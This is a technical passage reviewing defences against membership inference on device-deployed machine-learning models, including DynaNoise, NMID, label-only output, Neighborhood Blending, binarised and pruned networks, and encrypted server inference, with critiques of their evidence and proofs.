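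When Forough and Haddadi varied the three settings separately, the temperature had the largest effect on the attacks, and the two noise settings had little effect. But an attacker who knows the temperature T can undo that step by taking the logarithm of each returned probability and multiplying by T. This recovers the noisy logits up to an added constant, which doesn't change the softmax output. The attackers in these tests didn't try this, so even the CIFAR-10 results probably overstate the protection.

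The noise also has the least effect on confident answers, where it is needed most. It gets larger for these answers, but the gaps between their logits are larger still. For the record with logits (10, 0.5, 0), with σ₀ = 1 and λ = 2, the top probability would usually stay above 99% before the temperature step.

Forough and Haddadi assume that an attacker can't repeat a query often. That may hold for a server that limits requests, but the device's owner can repeat a query without limit. Averaging the recovered logits over 100 answers would shrink the noise to a tenth. Seeding the noise with a hash of the record, as MemGuard does, would prevent an attacker from averaging it out with exact repeats and would take very little extra computation, but the defence would be just as vulnerable to averaging over slightly altered records.

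DynaNoise, like MemGuard, offers no formal privacy guarantee and no protection against label-only attacks. It can also change the predicted label, which MemGuard does not. For the example record, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would put the second class ahead of the first about 4% of the time. The program could draw new noise whenever that happens.

*Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Liao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar method, NMID, for models that predict whether program code contains a security flaw. NMID can set the highest logit to zero and cap extreme loss values, but these steps did little by themselves. Most of the protection came from adding Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of up to 10, to both the logits and the loss. NMID works out the label first, so these changes don't affect it.

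An experiment compared NMID with MemGuard on one model, CodeBERT, against an attacker who sees the logits, the highest confidence and the loss. When the attacker used a neural network as the classifier, it ranked a member above a non-member with probability 0.995 without a defence, 0.777 with MemGuard and 0.623 with NMID at its highest noise level. At half that level, NMID did about as well as MemGuard.

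This is weak evidence that NMID is the better defence for ordinary scores. An attack on CodeBERT that used the logits and the confidence without the loss scored only 0.51, so nearly all the leakage in this test depended on the loss. Jia and colleagues designed MemGuard to alter confidence vectors, not a loss that the model reports separately. The losses are also odd. The median loss for CodeBERT's members was about 6.6, which would normally mean the model gave the correct class a probability of around 0.1%, yet the model was highly accurate.

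The strongest setting also makes the scores almost useless. If a two-class model is 99% sure, its logits differ by 4.6. The noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 14, so the wrong class would have the higher score 37% of the time. Liao and colleagues don't measure this distortion. An owner willing to accept it would do better to return no scores.

### Returning only the label or rounded scores

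A model that returns only the predicted class can't leak more about membership than the same model with MemGuard, because MemGuard never changes that class. It may leak less, because the scores that MemGuard returns with added noise can reveal more than the class alone.

The tests by Yang and colleagues support this. Across three datasets and four attacks, label-only output did better than MemGuard in nine of the 12 comparisons and matched it in the other three, all of which used the correctness attack.

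Returning only the label needs no defence classifier, extra memory or random numbers, and the device can even skip the softmax function. It also removes the timing leak caused by the search for noise. The only drawback is that the user can no longer tell a 51% prediction from a 99% one. If a hospital acts only on predictions above 80%, the device could return the label and whether the confidence exceeds 80%. This reveals a little more than the label alone but far less than a full confidence vector, and it never misstates the model's confidence.

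Rounding the scores is a weaker compromise. MemGuard's original tests included an attack that used scores rounded to one decimal place, which is all an attacker would see if the owner rounded them that way. Against undefended models, it was about as accurate as the same kind of attack on the full scores. An overfitted model's scores for members and non-members differ by much more than a tenth, so one decimal place is enough to tell many of them apart.

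### Borrowing answers from similar records

Zafar, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Blending*, replace the answer to a query with an average of the model's answers to similar training records. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the query and note the predicted class.
2. Collect all training records for which the model predicts the same class.
3. Choose a few of them at random, usually five, with a higher probability for records closer to the query.
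4. Return the average of the model's confidence vectors for the chosen records.

The label can't change, because the predicted class has the highest probability in every vector that goes into the average. Purifier makes members look like non-members, whereas this method makes non-members look like members, because every answer is now an average of members' vectors. So an honest user with an unusual new case may get a confident score that the model itself would not have given.

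The defence worked well on several older kinds of model. On shopping records in 100 classes, it cut the accuracy of a shadow-model attack on a random forest from 97.9% to 51.3%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 50.0% for a random forest, but only from 70.7% to 61.8% for a convolutional network, the kind of model a device would normally use for images. This is probably because two images can have similar pixel values without showing similar things.

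Zafar and colleagues also compare their results with Song and Mittal's tests of MemGuard, listing 74.2% attack accuracy for MemGuard on the Texas dataset and 49.4% for their own method. The two models can't have been both equally overfitted and tested with the same attacks, because the correctness attack alone was 74.2% accurate on Song and Mittal's model, and a defence that preserves every label can't reduce that accuracy.

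The method includes a proof of differential privacy, but the proof covers much less than the term suggests. Step 3 uses the exponential mechanism, in which the probability of choosing a record is proportional to exp(φ), where

φ = −ε · (distance to the query) / (2Δ)

and Δ is the most that replacing one record can change a distance. The theorem compares two lists of candidates that differ in a single record. It says that the probability of choosing any particular set of positions on the list differs by a factor of at most e^ε.

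The user, however, receives the average of the model's predictions for the chosen records, not those positions. The model learned from all of those records without any privacy protection, and the theorem doesn't limit what its predictions reveal. The theorem also covers only a single query, so by the standard accounting, 100 queries could use up 100 times ε.

Even in the part that the theorem covers, the proof does not match the algorithm. The proof assumes that the neighbours are chosen as a set in one draw, with each set's probability proportional to the product of its records' weights. The algorithm draws the records one after another, which gives different probabilities. For example, when choosing two records from three with weights 4, 2 and 1, the proof's method selects the first two 57% of the time and the algorithm selects them 61% of the time. Standard accounting for five successive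 draws gives a bound of 5ε instead of ε.

The more basic problem for a device is that the method needs the training data at every query, so the device would have to store the records that the defence is meant to protect. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, that would take about 154 MB. If a tenth of those share the predicted class, measuring the distances takes about 15 million MACs, more than half the computation in MemGuard's failing round. Zafar and colleagues describe the delay as low but give no timings.

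### Choosing a network that leaks less

All these methods alter the outputs of a model that still leaks information about which records it was trained on. Owners often have to shrink a network to fit it on a device anyway, and how they shrink it can increase or reduce that leakage.

Duddu and colleagues tested an extreme form of shrinking called binarisation, in which every weight and every intermediate value is either +1 or −1. Each value then takes one bit instead of 32. A processor can replace the multiplications with a logical operation, XNOR, that marks where two strings of bits agree. For strings of length N, the sum of products is

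2 × (number of agreements) − N

(The published formula has the opposite sign.) The first and last layers stay at full precision because training is otherwise unreliable.

Binarisation alone lowers accuracy a lot. Gecko recovers part of the loss by distillation, training the binarised network to reproduce the confidence vectors of a full-precision "teacher" network. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, followed by the accuracy of an attack that uses the highest confidence.

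| Network | Full precision | Binarised | Distilled from the same design | Distilled from DenseNet169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 80.3% / 60.4% | 66.8% / 51.4% | 73.5% / 51.9% | 76.2% / 53.5% |
| NiN | 86.2% / 56.7% | 78.7% / 51.8% | 83.5% / 53.9% | 83.7% / 55.0% |
| VGG | 89.0% / 58.7% | 74.6% / 52.7% | 81.6% / 55.0% | 85.8% / 54.2% |

The attack is simple, but stronger attacks would probably also lose accuracy, because binarisation reduced overfitting. AlexNet's gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 17.5 points to 1.8, or to 3.3 after distillation. By the earlier formula, these smaller gaps would lower the correctness attack's accuracy from 58.8% to 50.9% and 51.6% respectively, which MemGuard can't do. The protection also remains if somebody copies the model from the device, because binarisation doesn't hide the model's true output behind added noise.

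Some of the benefit may come from the model being weaker. The binarised AlexNet classified only 68.6% of its training images correctly, and a full-precision network that stopped training at that accuracy might leak equally little.

A small network at full precision may be the better choice. SqueezeNet, at 5 MB, was 81.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the attack on it was 53.1% accurate. AlexNet, at 240 MB, was slightly less accurate and leaked much more. SqueezeNet was also at least five points more accurate than every binarised AlexNet in the table. It would suit a phone or a Raspberry Pi, but it is too large for a typical microcontroller. The smallest binarised network that Duddu and colleagues tested, a 0.93 MB classifier of clothing images, would barely fit on one.

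Pruning is a more common way to shrink a network, but it can make leakage worse. The developer sets weights near zero to exactly zero, which lowers both the model's accuracy and the attack's, then retrains the remaining weights to restore the model's accuracy. In tests on clothing images, location records and shopping records, the attack was more accurate on the retrained network than on the original. Only very heavy pruning lowered the attack's accuracy again, and it also lowered the model's.

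According to Duddu and colleagues, this happens because fewer weights must now store what the whole network learned before, so each memorises more about the training records. The retraining itself may also contribute, because it shows the network the same records many more times. Giving an unpruned network the same extra training would separate the two explanations. In either case, an owner should test a pruned model for leakage after retraining rather than rely on a test of the original.

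Most microcontroller models use 8-bit weights, so the results for binarised (one-bit) networks don't apply to them. Rounding to 8 bits usually changes a model's answers very little, so there is little reason to expect it to hide membership. Sanjaya and Mishra's fully connected network had 8-bit weights, and the attack on its confidence scores still worked.

### Computing the noise on a server

A device with a network connection could have a server run the search. For a 10-class model, the device would send ten logits, or 40 bytes, and receive the altered vector back. This saves most of the energy the search would use, although the radio uses some. But it doesn't protect against an attacker who holds the device, because the device has already computed the true vector.

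Running the whole model on the server solves that problem and restores MemGuard's assumption that attackers see only the model's answers. But it loses most of the benefits of running the model on the device, because the monitor stops working without a connection, every answer has to wait for the network, and the wearer's readings go to someone else's computer.

Encrypted inference can keep those readings private. SIGuard uses three servers. The device splits each number x of its input into three random-looking numbers that add up to x, and each server receives two of the three. No server can read the input by itself, though any two could do so together. The owner splits the model and the defence classifier in the same way. The servers compute the answer and MemGuard's noise without seeing either, and only the user can reconstruct the final vector.

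The encryption alone doesn't prevent membership inference, because the user still receives a confidence vector. Wang and colleagues attacked four existing systems for encrypted inference with up to 99% accuracy on the Location dataset, about the same as without encryption. These systems replace the softmax function with approximations, and in some cases the leak was worse than without encryption. Under one approximation, LiRA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60.5% to 86.6%.

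The search was shortened because it is far slower on split data. The table gives the time and amount of data for one query when the servers share a fast local network.

| Search | CIFAR-10: time | CIFAR-10: data | CIFAR-100: time | CIFAR-100: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds of 300 steps | 32.0 s | 150 MB | 85.3 s | 3.8 GB |
| 3 rounds of 10 steps | 1.1 s | 5.4 MB | 2.4 s | 130 MB |

Running ResNet34, a mid-sized image network, under encryption takes 3.3 seconds without the defence, so an extra second is tolerable. Distance between the servers adds far more time. Over a simulated long-distance connection with a 20-millisecond delay, the short search for an eight-class model took about 114 seconds instead of one, because the servers must constantly exchange messages. The servers therefore need to be close together, but independent enough that no two of them collude.

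The operations that take the most time also differ from those on a microcontroller. In ordinary computation, the defence classifier's multiplications make up nearly all the work. On split data, they take only about a tenth of the time for CIFAR-10, while the softmax function and the square root that sets the step length take about two thirds.

Wang and colleagues prove that a server working with a dishonest user learns nothing beyond the user's own input and the final answer. They claim that this also stops membership inference, but they assume that MemGuard defends perfectly. Encryption can keep the noise secret, but it doesn't improve how well the noise hides members.
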